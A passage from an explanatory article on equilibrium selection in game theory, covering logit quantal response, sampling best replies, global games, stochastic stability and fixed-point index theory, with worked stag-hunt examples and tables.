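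| Noise level η | Share hunting stag |
| --- | --- |
| Infinite | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| 0.25 | 0.000006 |

The branch leads to all-Hare. At x = 1/2, Stag earns 2 and Hare earns 3, so at every finite noise level F(1/2) is below 1/2 and 1/2 is not a fixed point. The branch drops below 1/2 as soon as the noise becomes finite and can't cross back, and the only Nash equilibrium below 1/2 is all-Hare. Because this argument uses only the best reply to an even split, the branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in any symmetric two-action coordination game with a single population.

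One interpretation is that players start out knowing nothing about the game and make fewer mistakes as they gain experience. That fits a new game better than an established custom. If 90% of a village already hunts stag and η is 0.25, that share rises to 97.2%, regardless of the branch from infinite noise.

### The general theorem

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost every finite game, the branch that starts from uniformly random play leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, extends the result to many other noisy reply rules. The proof has three parts:

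- When noise is high enough, the noisy map is a contraction, so it has only one fixed point. In the stag hunt the slope of F never exceeds 1/η, so any η above 1 is enough.
- For almost all payoffs, the fixed points at all noise levels together form smooth curves that never fork. The curve from the starting point can't stop partway or return to its start, so it must continue to zero noise.
- The limit must be a Nash equilibrium, because the chance of choosing an action that clearly earns less goes to zero.

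The curve may double back, so following it may require raising the noise for a while before lowering it again. *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (Turocy, 2005) showed how to follow the curve efficiently by computer, even in large games, and the software package Gambit uses a method based on this work. Turocy also interpreted the curve as an analogue of Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure, which selects one equilibrium by following a path from initial uncertainty.

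Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026) note in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* that the branch's endpoint always has index +1, so the branch can't end at a tipping point such as x = 3/4.

"Almost every game" excludes some familiar ones, including Hawk–Dove between two separate players. Playing Hawk half the time is a fixed point of that game at every noise level, but at η = 0.5 the branch splits in three, with one path to each Nash equilibrium. Zhang gives an example with the same payoff differences and avoids the problem in symmetric games by following only states in which both players behave alike. The branch then stays at one half, which is the game's evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Zhang shows that the same happens in every symmetric two-player game with an ESS that uses all the actions.

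### When one player has more at stake

Turocy also concluded that the branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, showed that it need not. A failure requires players with different payoffs. For example:

| | Both choose action 1 | Both choose action 2 | They choose differently |
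| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 earns | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Player 2 earns | 45 | 55 | 0 |

Multiplying the two players' losses from leaving each equilibrium gives 6 × 45 = 270 for action 1 and 4 × 55 = 220 for action 2, so action 1 is risk-dominant. But against an even split, player 1 prefers action 1 by only 1 point, while player 2 prefers action 2 by 5. As noise falls from infinity, player 2 therefore favours action 2 well before player 1 has much of a preference. When η reaches 12.3, player 2 chooses action 1 only 40% of the time, which makes player 1 indifferent. Below that noise level both players favour action 2, and the branch ends at the equilibrium where both play it.

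If we divide player 2's payoffs by ten, nobody's best replies change and action 1 is still risk-dominant, but the branch now leads to action 1. Like Milchtaich's static test, this method requires the players' payoffs to be on a common scale.

The branch does lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium if both players prefer that equilibrium's action when the opponent is equally likely to play either action. If only one player does, *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) shows that the branch still leads there if, against such an opponent, the payoff difference between the two actions is larger for that player than for the other. The result holds for every noisy reply rule that treats players and actions alike and depends only on payoff differences.

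The noise must be restricted in some way. Zhang cites a 2008 result by Haile and colleagues that, with no restriction on the errors, a quantal response equilibrium can match any choice probabilities in any game. Even among reasonable rules, the shape of the noise can affect which equilibrium is selected. For the noise in Harsanyi's logarithmic games, Zhang and Hofbauer found that the branch leads to the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots of payoffs. In the example this is again action 2, with a sum of 9.42 against 9.16.

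### Replying to a small sample

Players can also make mistakes because they have seen too few of their opponents' actions. In *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection* (Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux, 2015), each player who revises their action knows the payoffs, observes the actions of k randomly chosen opponents, and plays the best reply to that sample.

With k = 2, a hunter chooses Stag only if both opponents hunted stag, since one out of two is below the required 3/4. The best-reply map becomes x², the same map as for hunters who try each action twice, so all-Stag is again unstable. Under gradual adjustment, the share hunting stag falls from 99% to 1% in only about 9 units of time.

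Stag can decline even when only some revisers are poorly informed. Suppose a share α of revisers observe two hunters and the rest observe the whole population. When x is above 3/4, those who observe the whole population choose Stag, so the share of revisers choosing Stag is αx² + 1 − α. This is less than x when α is above 1/(1 + x), so Stag declines from every state below x = 1 if α is above 4/7. With samples of three hunters, the threshold for α falls to about 43%.

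Oyama and colleagues' general theorem uses p-dominance. An action is p-dominant if it is the only best reply whenever at least a share p of the population plays it. Under the theorem, a 1/k-dominant equilibrium is asymptotically stable and attracts play from almost every starting state if small samples are common enough, meaning that the chances of drawing samples of size k or less meet a lower bound. If two hare hunters earned slightly more than 3 each, Hare would be 1/4-dominant. The theorem would then apply if 37% of revisers drew samples of four, however many opponents the others observed.

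*Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) combines the two imperfections by having players make a logit reply to a small sample. When each player observes one opponent, every population game has a unique equilibrium, and play reaches it from any starting state. The same is true of two-action games when each player observes two opponents. In the stag hunt, the map is then a quadratic in x. It lies above the diagonal at x = 0, because some hunters choose Stag by mistake, and below it at x = 1, because some choose Hare by mistake. A quadratic that meets both conditions must cross the diagonal exactly once between these points.

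Osawa shows that if a two-action coordination game has a 1/k-dominant action and players observe k opponents, there is exactly one equilibrium at every noise level, and it approaches the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise goes to zero.

Sampling error can matter even when samples are fairly large. At η = 0.25, hunters who observe everyone have a stable equilibrium with 97.2% hunting stag. If each observes only 20 others, that equilibrium disappears and only the one near all-Hare remains. Osawa's approximation for large samples explains why the shift is toward Hare. Sampling error acts like a bonus to the action whose estimated payoff varies more around the average estimated payoff, weighted by how many people choose each action. When nearly everyone chooses Stag, the bonus goes to Hare.

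### Small doubts about payoffs

A global game leaves the reply rule exact but gives each player a slightly wrong estimate of the payoffs, as in the earlier stag hunt where each hunter privately estimates a hare's value.

The threshold in that game is an estimate of 2. A hunter with that estimate thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, and so is indifferent between the two. If a hare is actually worth 3 and the errors are small, both hunters' estimates are well above 2, so both hunt hare.

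The number of steps in the reasoning depends on the size of the errors. Suppose a hare's value is equally likely to be anything in a wide range, and each estimate of it is off by up to 0.1 in either direction. The highest estimate at which anyone might hunt stag starts at 4 and falls to 3.85, then 3.73, then 3.62. It drops below 3 on the eleventh step and approaches 2. Hunters who think a hare is worth less than nothing hunt stag, and similar reasoning raises the estimate below which everyone hunts stag from 0 to 2.

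No step can be longer than twice the largest error, so with errors of up to 0.01 it takes at least 50 steps to get from 4 to 3. Smaller errors mean the hunters need a longer chain of reasoning. Long chains were also the main weakness of dominance solvability, and few people are likely to follow this one consciously.

With more than two actions, the chain of reasoning may not lead to a single outcome. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (Golden, 2026) builds on a 2025 theorem by Veiel about two-player games with strategic complementarity. Apart from a technical condition on the payoffs, the theorem shows that vanishing errors leave one outcome unless the game contains a certain kind of better-response cycle. In such a cycle, players take turns switching to actions that raise their own payoffs until they are back where they began. The reasoning can then go round the cycle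 instead of settling on one outcome.

Golden proves that there are no such cycles if each player's payoff is a function of their own action multiplied by a function of the other's. Suppose two players each choose an effort of 1, 2 or 3, and a player who chooses a against b earns a(b − 1.8). A player gains by raising effort if the other chooses 2 or 3, and by lowering it if the other chooses 1. Once both choose at least 2, neither gains by lowering effort, and once both choose 1, neither gains by raising it. Play can't return to a state where one chooses 1 and the other chooses more, so there is no cycle.

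The result holds for any number of actions and under small enough changes to the payoffs. Without the product form, cycles can occur, but only if each player has at least three actions. Two-action games such as the stag hunt therefore always have a unique limit.

### Where the three methods disagree

In the stag hunt, all three methods depend on the best reply to an even split between stag and hare, which is hare. The logit branch starts at an even split. A hunter who samples two others and sees one play stag and the other play hare is replying to an even split. In the global game, a hunter at the threshold expects the others to split evenly.

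With three actions, the methods no longer start from the same comparison. The logit branch starts with a third of players on each action, while a mixed sample of two still gives half the weight to each of two actions. Zhang has an example in which this matters:

| Own action | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Action 1 is 1/2-dominant, so players who sample two opponents choose it whenever either opponent does, and it takes over starting from any positive share. Zhang lists global games among the methods that select a 1/2-dominant equilibrium. But when a third of players choose each action, action 3 earns the most. As noise falls, action 3 becomes more common, which helps action 2 more than action 1. Action 2 then overtakes both, and the branch ends at action 2.

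Oyama and colleagues use a game of Young's in which action 2 is the best reply to an even three-way split:

| Own action | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

No action is 1/2-dominant in this game. If at least half the population plays 2 or 3, action 1 is never a best reply, so it dies out under samples of two. Of the remaining actions, 3 earns 6.5 against an even split and 2 earns 6, so play goes to action 3 from almost every starting state. The logit branch also leads to action 3. Action 2 is the most common at first, but its advantage shrinks as action 1 disappears, and action 3 overtakes it at η of about 3.3. Recurring mistakes, by contrast, favour action 2.

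| Game | Logit branch | Samples of two | Global game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag hunt | Hare | Hare | Hare |
| Unequal stakes | 2 | 1 or 2, depending on the start | 1 |
| Zhang's game | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Young's game | 3 | 3 | Complementarity fails |

The logit branch is also sensitive to actions that no rational player would use. Zhang (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games*, found that in a symmetric two-player game, adding one suitably chosen dominated action can make the branch lead to any strict equilibrium. In one of Zhang's examples, action 1 earns 5 against itself and 2 against action 2, while action 2 earns 1 against action 1 and 4 against itself. The branch leads to action 1. Zhang then adds an action 3 that always earns less than action 2. Against action 3, action 2 earns 7 and action 1 earns 0. While noise is high, enough people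 play action 3 to make action 2 the most profitable, and the branch leads to action 2 instead. Players who best-reply to samples never choose action 3, so it dies out and almost every starting state still leads to action 1.

Which equilibrium survives can also depend on how finely the choices are divided. In one of Yi's games, players choose an effort on a continuous scale, and each earns a times the group's lowest effort, minus b times the square of the gap between their own effort and the lowest. Any effort level is an equilibrium if all players choose it, but as the noise vanishes, the logit equilibria all approach the highest effort.

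Risk dominance shows why a continuous scale matters. Suppose two players choose between neighbouring efforts that differ by d. If the other player is equally likely to choose either, the higher effort earns d(a − bd)/2 more on average than the lower one, so it is risk-dominant only if d is below a/b. With a = 1 and b = 2, that threshold is 0.5, so the higher effort is risk-dominant if players choose in steps of 0.1, and the lower one is if they must choose whole numbers.

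## Which equilibrium is played most when mistakes never stop?

In a logit equilibrium, mistakes change how many hunters choose each action, but they never move the population from one equilibrium to another. In a finite population they occasionally can, because if enough stag hunters hunt hare by mistake on the same day, hare becomes the best reply and the rest follow. As long as mistakes continue, play will eventually visit every state, so we compare equilibria by how much time play spends at each.

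*Long-Run Behavior of Stochastic Evolutionary Games with Many Players* (Miękisz, 2012) credits Dean Foster and Peyton Young with introducing stochastic stability in 1990. A state is stochastically stable if play still spends a positive share of its time there as the rate of mistakes goes to zero. Two papers then used the idea to choose between strict equilibria. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) studied a finite population in which successful actions spread but mutations can occur in every period. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) studied people who respond to partial information about past play and sometimes make mistakes.

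### A hundred hunters

Suppose each of 100 hunters plays the stag hunt against all the others every day. Each chooses the best reply to what the other 99 did the day before, except that with probability ε they do the opposite. Stag is the best reply if at least 75 of the others hunted stag.

If everyone is hunting stag, it takes 25 mistakes on one day to end stag hunting. The remaining 75 stag hunters each see only 74 others hunting stag and switch to Hare. The 25 who erred switch back to Stag, but they are too few, and a day later everyone hunts hare. If everyone is hunting hare, it takes 76 mistakes on one day to establish stag hunting. In either case, fewer mistakes have no lasting effect.

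When ε is small, the daily chance of leaving all-Stag is roughly proportional to ε²⁵, and the chance of leaving all-Hare to ε⁷⁶. Over a long period, play must move from all-Stag to all-Hare about as often as it moves back, so the ratio of time near all-Hare to time near all-Stag is roughly proportional to ε²⁵/ε⁷⁶ = ε⁻⁵¹. Even at ε = 0.1, play spends about 2 × 10⁴⁹ times as long near all-Hare as near all-Stag, and halving ε multiplies the ratio by more than 2⁵¹. Only all-Hare is stochastically stable, wherever play starts.

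In large populations, the number of mistakes needed to leave an equilibrium is proportional to the size of its basin. Counting mistakes therefore selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in every symmetric two-action coordination game.

In Young's model, the mistakes can happen in different periods. As Kah and Walzl (2015) describe it in *Stochastic stability in a learning dynamic with best response to noisy play*, one person takes each role in each period, looks at a random sample of recent play, and chooses the best reply to it. With samples of five, a hunter chooses Hare after seeing at least two hares, and Stag after seeing at least four stags. Two mistakes by people in the same role can therefore end stag hunting if the next few people in the other role happen to sample both, while ending hare hunting takes four mistakes.

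### Counting mistakes along trees

With three or more equilibria, play can move between them by several routes, as in Young's three-action game from earlier. Two people who match on action 1, 2 or 3 each earn 6, 7 or 8 respectively. Action 2 also earns 5 against either of the others, and action 3 earns 5 against action 2. Action 1 earns 0 against either of the others, and action 3 earns 0 against action 1.

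All three actions are strict equilibria. In a population of 1,000 whose members revise at random times, the approximate numbers of mistakes needed to move between them are

| Starting from | To reach all-1 | To reach all-2 | To reach all-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-1 | – | 125 | 400 |
| All-2 | 875 | – | 400 |
| All-3 | 833 | 375 | – |

A tree has one state as its root and one arrow out of every other state, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The stochastically stable state is the root of the tree whose arrows require the fewest mistakes in total.

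| Root | Cheapest tree | Mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All-1 | 2 → 3 → 1 | 400 + 833 = 1,233 |
| All-2 | 1 → 2 and 3 → 2 | 125 + 375 = 500 |
| All-3 | 1 → 2 → 3 | 125 + 400 = 525 |

Action 2 is selected by a narrow margin. The method works because, as Staudigl explains, a state's long-run frequency is proportional to a sum over all the trees that lead to it. Each tree contributes the product of the probabilities of its moves. A tree with cost T contributes in proportion to εᵀ, so the lowest-cost tree dominates the sum as ε goes to zero.

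If people could choose only between actions 2 and 3, they would play action 3 most, since it would take 600 mistakes to leave all-3 and 400 to leave all-2. Action 3 also risk-dominates action 1. But when all three actions are available, people at all-3 can also play action 1 by mistake. Once 375 of them do, actions 2 and 3 both earn 5 on average, and any further mistake moves the population to action 2. Miękisz credits Young with showing that an action can risk-dominate every other action without being stochastically stable.

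### Radius and coradius

The number of trees per root grows from three with three states to 100 million with ten. Ellison (2000) gives a shortcut that often avoids counting them. An equilibrium's radius is the smallest number of mistakes that can take play out of its basin. Its coradius is the smallest number needed to reach it from the hardest starting state. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the equilibrium is the only stochastically stable state.

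In Young's game, all-2 passes the radius–coradius test because its radius, 400, exceeds its coradius, 375. The coradius also bounds the expected time to reach all-2 from any starting state, which grows no faster than ε⁻³⁷⁵ as the mistake probability ε falls.

The test is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose play can settle in states A, B and C. It takes 30 mistakes to get from A to B, 30 to get from B to either of the others, 60 to get from A to C, and 40 to leave C. The radius of C is 40 and its coradius is 60, so C fails the test. But the 60 mistakes needn't happen all at once, because play can rest at B after the first 30. The waits to leave A and B are each of order ε⁻³⁰, so the total time to get from A to C is also of order ε⁻³⁰, even if play falls back to A a few times.

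Ellison's modified coradius allows for this by subtracting the radius of each resting place along the way. For C it is 60 − 30 = 30, which is less than C's radius of 40, so C is stochastically stable. Ellison argues more generally that evolution is faster, and therefore more powerful, when it can proceed in small steps.

### When mistake rates depend on the state

All of these counts assume that people are equally prone to mistakes in every state. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) showed that the selection result depends on this assumption. For example, if mistakes are experiments, people who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment, while people stuck at a worse equilibrium might experiment to escape it.

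Suppose hunters err at rate ε when Hare is the best reply but only at rate ε⁴ when Stag is. With ε = 0.1, they err in one choice in 10 when Hare is best and one in 10,000 when Stag is. The probability of leaving all-Hare is still of order ε⁷⁶, but the probability of leaving all-Stag is now of order (ε⁴)²⁵ = ε¹⁰⁰, so all-Stag is stochastically stable. Replacing the 4 in ε⁴ with any exponent above 76/25 = 3.04 gives the same result.

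Bergin and Lipman prove that for any long-run distribution the process could have without mistakes, some choice of mistake rates makes long-run play approach that distribution as the rates go to zero. For example, the rates could be chosen so that play approaches 70% of the time at all-Stag and 30% at all-Hare. Without restrictions on how mistake rates vary, adding mistakes therefore doesn't rule out any of these distributions.

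The limit is more robust if the rates differ only by a constant factor. If stag hunters always err a thousandth as often as hare hunters, the exponents are still 25 and 76, and all-Hare is still selected as ε goes to zero. But the limit can be misleading about play at any actual rate of mistakes. When hare hunters err 10% of the time and stag hunters 0.01%, play spends about 10²² times as long at all-Stag as at all-Hare. It spends more time at all-Hare only once ε is below about 0.035.

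Experience could also affect which equilibrium is played most. Bergin and Lipman report that Lawrence Blume found several possible long-run outcomes when a state's mistake rate falls quickly with the number of visits to it. States that happen to be visited often early on may then become very hard to leave.

### Modelling the mistakes

Bergin and Lipman conclude that theorists need to model what mistakes are and why they occur. One such model is the logit reply, in which a mistake is less likely the more it lowers the player's payoff. The probit reply also has this property, but it assumes that players perceive payoffs with normally distributed errors, which makes mistakes with large losses rarer still. When the noise η is low, the probability of a mistake that loses d is roughly exp(−d/η) under logit and exp(−d²/2η) under probit.

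In the stag hunt, logit and probit both favour Hare more strongly than a fixed mistake rate does. The first hunter to leave all-Hare loses 3, while the first to leave all-Stag loses 1. These losses shrink towards zero as play approaches the tipping point. When the difficulty of each step is added up, leaving Hare is about 3 times as hard as leaving Stag with a fixed rate, 9 times under logit, and 27 times under probit.

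Staudigl cites Sandholm's 2010 result that, in symmetric two-action games with random matching, every noisy best reply of this kind selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. The selection can be reversed only if mistakes depend on something other than the payoff lost by making them, such as how satisfied people are with their current payoff. The reply to Bergin and Lipman therefore depends on the assumption that people make mistakes less often when they would lose more by them.

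In 2011 Staudigl extended the analysis to games between two populations with different payoffs, where the three models can disagree. Here is an example:

| | Both choose action 1 | Both choose action 2 | They choose differently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 earns | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Player 2 earns | 35 | 65 | 0 |

Action 2 is risk-dominant, because 4 × 65 = 260 is more than 6 × 35 = 210. With 100 people in each population, the difficulty of leaving each equilibrium is

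| Model of mistakes | Leaving action 1 | Leaving action 2 | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rate | 35 | 40 | 2 |
| Logit | 35 × 6 = 210 | 65 × 4 = 260 | 2 |
| Probit | about 35 × 6²/2 = 630 | about 65 × 4²/2 = 520 | 1 |

When the mistake rate is fixed, only the number of mistakes matters. The easiest way to leave action 1 takes 35 mistakes in population 1, and the easiest way to leave action 2 takes 40 in population 2. Under logit and probit, nearly all the mistakes come from population 1, which loses less from each one. Probit squares the losses, so it gives more weight to the difference between population 1's loss per mistake at the first equilibrium (6) and at the second (4).

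Staudigl's general results are

- A fixed mistake rate selects the risk-dominant equilibrium if the two populations are the same size, but not always otherwise. If population 1 in the example had 200 members, leaving action 1 would take 60 mistakes and leaving action 2 would take 40, so action 1 would be selected.
- Logit mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium whatever the population sizes.
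- Probit mistakes are certain to select it when the populations are the same size and have equal stakes, but with unequal stakes they may not.

With only one player in each role, a fixed rate selects nothing, because a single mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium.

The logit result also shows that recurring mistakes and the logit branch can select different equilibria. In the earlier game with unequal stakes, where player 2 earned 45 or 55, the branch from infinite noise led to action 2. Recurring logit mistakes select action 1 in that game, because the difficulty of leaving action 1 is 270, compared with 220 for action 2.

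### Attitudes to risk

So far players have cared only about average payoffs. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* changes how players evaluate an uncertain payoff R. Its value to them is

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

where E denotes the average. A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes, so the player is risk-seeking. A negative β gives extra weight to bad ones, so the player is risk-averse. As β approaches zero, the value approaches the ordinary average.

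In the stag hunt, a hare is worth 3 for certain and only Stag is risky. Stag becomes the best reply when the share hunting stag exceeds (e³ᵝ − 1)/(e⁴ᵝ − 1). With 100 hunters and a fixed mistake rate, this gives

| β | Tipping point | Mistakes to leave Stag | Mistakes to leave Hare | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.97 | about 3 | about 97 | Hare |
| 0 | 0.75 | about 25 | about 75 | Hare |
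| 0.61 | 0.50 | about 50 | about 50 | Neither |
| 1 | 0.36 | about 64 | about 36 | Stag |

At β = 0.61, a hunter values a fair coin toss between 4 and 0 at 3, which is the payoff from hunting hare. Hunters with a higher β are more risk-seeking and select all-Stag, the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while those with a lower β select all-Hare, the maximin equilibrium, in which everyone plays the action with the best worst-case payoff. Under logit mistakes, the switch happens at about β = 0.90. If one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, it is stochastically stable at every β in a large enough population.

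Hunters must therefore like risk quite a lot before recurring mistakes favour Stag. The result also depends on each hunter facing one random partner. A hunter with many partners who cared about the total payoff would face little risk relative to that total, because good and bad matches would largely even out.

### How long the long run is

Even if all-Hare takes nearly all the long-run frequency, a population that starts at all-Stag may have to wait a very long time to get there. With one round a day and a fixed mistake rate, the average waits are

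| Mistake rate | 10 hunters | 100 hunters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2 weeks | 210 years |
| 5% | 3 months | 150 million years |
| 1% | 24 years | 2 × 10²⁴ years |

Stochastic stability describes which equilibrium is played most in the long run as the mistake rate approaches zero, which is also when switches between equilibria take longest. If a village of 100 hunts stag and rarely makes mistakes, its starting point predicts what it will be doing next year far better than the long-run frequency of each equilibrium does.

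Glenn Ellison drew attention to this problem in 1993 and showed that waits can be much shorter when people interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 hunters live in a circle, hunt only with their two next-door neighbours, and revise their choices one at a time. If one neighbour hunts stag and the other hunts hare, a hunter faces an even split, so the best reply is Hare.

When everyone hunts stag, one mistake can now be enough to move the whole circle to Hare. If a neighbour revises before the person who erred does, two hare hunters end up side by side, and neither has a reason to switch back. The people on either side of them switch to Hare when they next revise, then their neighbours do, and so on around the circle. If each hunter revises about once a day and errs 1% of the time, a lasting pair appears within a day or two on average, and hare hunting takes over in a few weeks.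 Moving from all-Hare to all-Stag would take 50 mistakes, one by every second hunter.

Waits can also be short in Young's model, because the number of mistakes needed to leave an equilibrium depends on the sample size, not the population size. With samples of five, the wait to leave Stag is of order ε⁻². These replies support the prediction only where people respond to a few neighbours or a few recent events. In the original setting, where everyone responds to everyone, the waits are still as long as those in the table.

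Stochastic stability can also fail to predict play in large populations, even when players interact only with neighbours. Miękisz studied three-action games on a square grid, where players make logit replies to their nearest neighbours. In some of these games, one action is payoff-dominant, stochastically stable, and the best reply whenever at least half of a player's opponents choose it. Yet at any low fixed noise level, players hardly ever choose that action if the population is large enough.

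In a large population someone is always making a mistake, so play is rarely exactly at an equilibrium and spends its time in the many states close to one. If mistakes reduce payoffs less at a rival equilibrium, play can visit far more states close to that one, and with enough players these outweigh the advantage of the stochastically stable equilibrium. Even a dominated action can change which equilibrium is played most in this way. Making the noise low enough to restore the prediction may require extremely careful play, and Miękisz suggests that players might not find so much care worthwhile.

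## Which equilibria are unstable under every reasonable adjustment rule?

Recurring mistakes can favour all-Hare over all-Stag, but this depends on how people make them. Ruling out the tipping point at x = 3/4 takes much weaker assumptions, because any rule that makes the better action more common moves play away from it. With more players or actions, an equilibrium's stability can depend on the rule, but the fixed-point index, a whole number attached to each equilibrium, identifies some that are unstable under a very wide class of rules.

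### Counting crossings

The index of a fixed point is the sign of 1 − B′, where B′ is the reply slope at that point. The index is +1 if the slope is below 1, where the graph of B crosses the diagonal from above to below, and −1 if the slope is above 1, where it crosses from below to above.

The graph can't start below the diagonal at the left edge of the square or end above it at the right edge. The indices of its crossings therefore alternate between +1 and −1, beginning and ending with +1, so they sum to +1. In the stag hunt with logit replies at η = 0.25, only the middle fixed point has a slope above 1, so the indices are +1, −1 and +1. They are the same without noise, because an equilibrium where B jumps has the index it would have under a smooth map close to B.

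With several players, the index is the sign of det(I − DB), where DB is the matrix of reply slopes. This determinant is the product of 1 − μ over all the eigenvalues μ of DB. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose factors multiply to a positive number, so the index is −1 exactly when an odd number of real eigenvalues are above 1. At least one eigenvalue is then above 1, so some displacement grows whether the players jump simultaneously or adjust gradually. The equilibrium remains unstable if some players adjust faster than others, because different speeds only multiply the rows of I − DB by positive numbers, which leaves the determinant negative.

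In the four-agent line with δ = 0.8, the determinant is −0.51 at the symmetric equilibrium and 0.36 at each of the two equilibria with a free rider. The indices are −1, +1 and +1, which again sum to +1.

### Why the indices always sum to +1

Suppose we gradually replace the best-reply map with a constant map, which sends every state to the same point. The constant map has one fixed point, where all the slopes are zero and the determinant is 1, so its total index is +1. Fixed points move during the change, but an index can change only where the determinant passes through zero. When that happens, fixed points appear or vanish in groups whose indices cancel, so the total stays the same. The total index of the best-reply map is therefore also +1.

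With infinite noise, the logit reply is a constant map with one fixed point. In the stag hunt, two more fixed points appear together as the noise falls. The map's slope is above 1 at one of them and below 1 at the other, so their indices cancel.

An equilibrium is regular if its determinant is not zero, and in almost every finite game all the equilibria are regular. Such a game has an odd number of equilibria, and those with index +1 outnumber those with index −1 by one. Strict equilibria have index +1 because the best reply is constant near them.

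A nonzero index also guarantees that any small enough change to the payoffs leaves an equilibrium nearby. Pahl (2026), in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*, discusses a three-player game with two actions, a and b, where everyone choosing each action half the time is an equilibrium with determinant zero. If we pay each player any extra amount up to 0.04 for choosing a, no equilibrium remains nearby. If we instead pay them 0.04 for choosing b, there are two nearby equilibria, with everyone choosing a with probability 0.4 in one and 0.6 in the other. These have opposite indices, so the original equilibrium has index 0. Pahl proves that an isolated mixed equilibrium of a three-player game can have any integer index, although a regular one can only have index +1 or −1.

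### The theorem of Demichelis and Ritzberger

Some equilibria belong to a line or a surface of equilibria, so a general theorem has to cover whole components. It uses the Euler characteristic, a number that depends on a component's shape. To calculate it for a surface, divide the surface into corners, edges and faces, then take the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces:

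- A point has one corner, so its characteristic is 1.
- A line segment has two corners and one edge, which gives 2 − 1 = 1.
- A circle, bent into a triangle, gives 3 − 3 = 0.
- A sphere, flattened into a four-sided pyramid with triangular faces, gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2.

An equivalent method is to slide the points slightly along the shape and add up the indices of those that don't move. Rotating a circle moves every point, so the sum is 0. Rotating a sphere leaves only the two poles in place, each with index +1, so the sum is 2.

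*From evolutionary to strategic stability* (Demichelis and Ritzberger, 2000) covers all smooth adjustment rules under which no player moves against their own payoff, given the others' current play. Players may adjust at different speeds and follow different rules. If a component of equilibria is asymptotically stable under even one rule in this class, its index must equal its Euler characteristic. For a single point, the index must therefore be +1.

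McLennan sketches a proof along these lines, starting with rules that come to rest only at Nash equilibria:

1. Mix any such rule with a standard one that moves players towards better replies. Away from equilibrium, the standard rule raises somebody's payoff and neither rule lowers anybody's, so their movements can't cancel out. The mixture therefore has no extra resting points, and we can turn one rule into the other without changing the component's index. This index is also the one that the component has under the best-reply map.
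2. Now suppose that the component is asymptotically stable under the rule. Some quantity then falls along every nearby path, so there is a region around the component that play never leaves.
3. Take the map that sends each state in this region to where play will be after a short time. Its only fixed points are the equilibria in the component, and it gives them the index from step 1.
4. Let the time grow until the map brings the whole region very close to the component. We can then adjust the map so that it slides every state on to the component and leaves states already there where they are. The index of this final map is the component's Euler characteristic.
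5. No fixed point crossed the edge of the region during these changes, so the index in step 3 equals the one in step 4.

The class also covers rules with extra resting points, such as the replicator dynamic, because an arbitrarily small change to the rule removes them. It excludes rules under which players mistakenly switch to worse actions, for example because they judge actions by a few trials.

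The theorem also applies to the game that Milionis and colleagues used for their impossibility result, in which the equilibria form a closed loop. The loop is the only component, so its index is +1. Its Euler characteristic is 0, and because the two numbers differ, no rule in the class can make the loop asymptotically stable. McLennan calls this instability "rather delicate" because slight changes to the payoffs produce games with strict equilibria, which are stable.

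### An unstable equilibrium with index +1

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose two players each choose one of three actions, and each earns 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. There are seven equilibria:

| Equilibria | Number | Index of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both play the same action for certain | 3 | +1 |
| Both mix evenly over the same two actions | 3 | −1 |
| Both mix evenly over all three actions | 1 | +1 |

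The first three equilibria are strict. Each of the next three is a tipping point in the two-action game left after removing the third action. Removing an action that is not a best reply to an equilibrium doesn't change that equilibrium's index. The last equilibrium must have index +1 because the indices sum to +1.

This last equilibrium is nevertheless unstable under every rule in the class. The players always earn the same amount, so if neither moves against their own payoff, this shared payoff never falls. It is 1/3 at the equilibrium. If both players shift slightly to (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), it rises to 0.3334, and play can't return to the equilibrium because the payoff would have to fall.

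The index does not detect this instability because it depends only on whether the number of real eigenvalues above 1 is odd or even. If a single population plays this game with a smoothed best reply, the slope has the same large value s in two independent directions, so the determinant is (1 − s)², which is positive however large s is.

Josef Hofbauer called an equilibrium learnable if it is asymptotically stable under at least one rule of this kind. In *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium*, Du (2026) proves a partial converse: in almost every symmetric two-player game with a single population, every equilibrium with index +1 is learnable. The three-action game is an exception that small payoff changes would remove.

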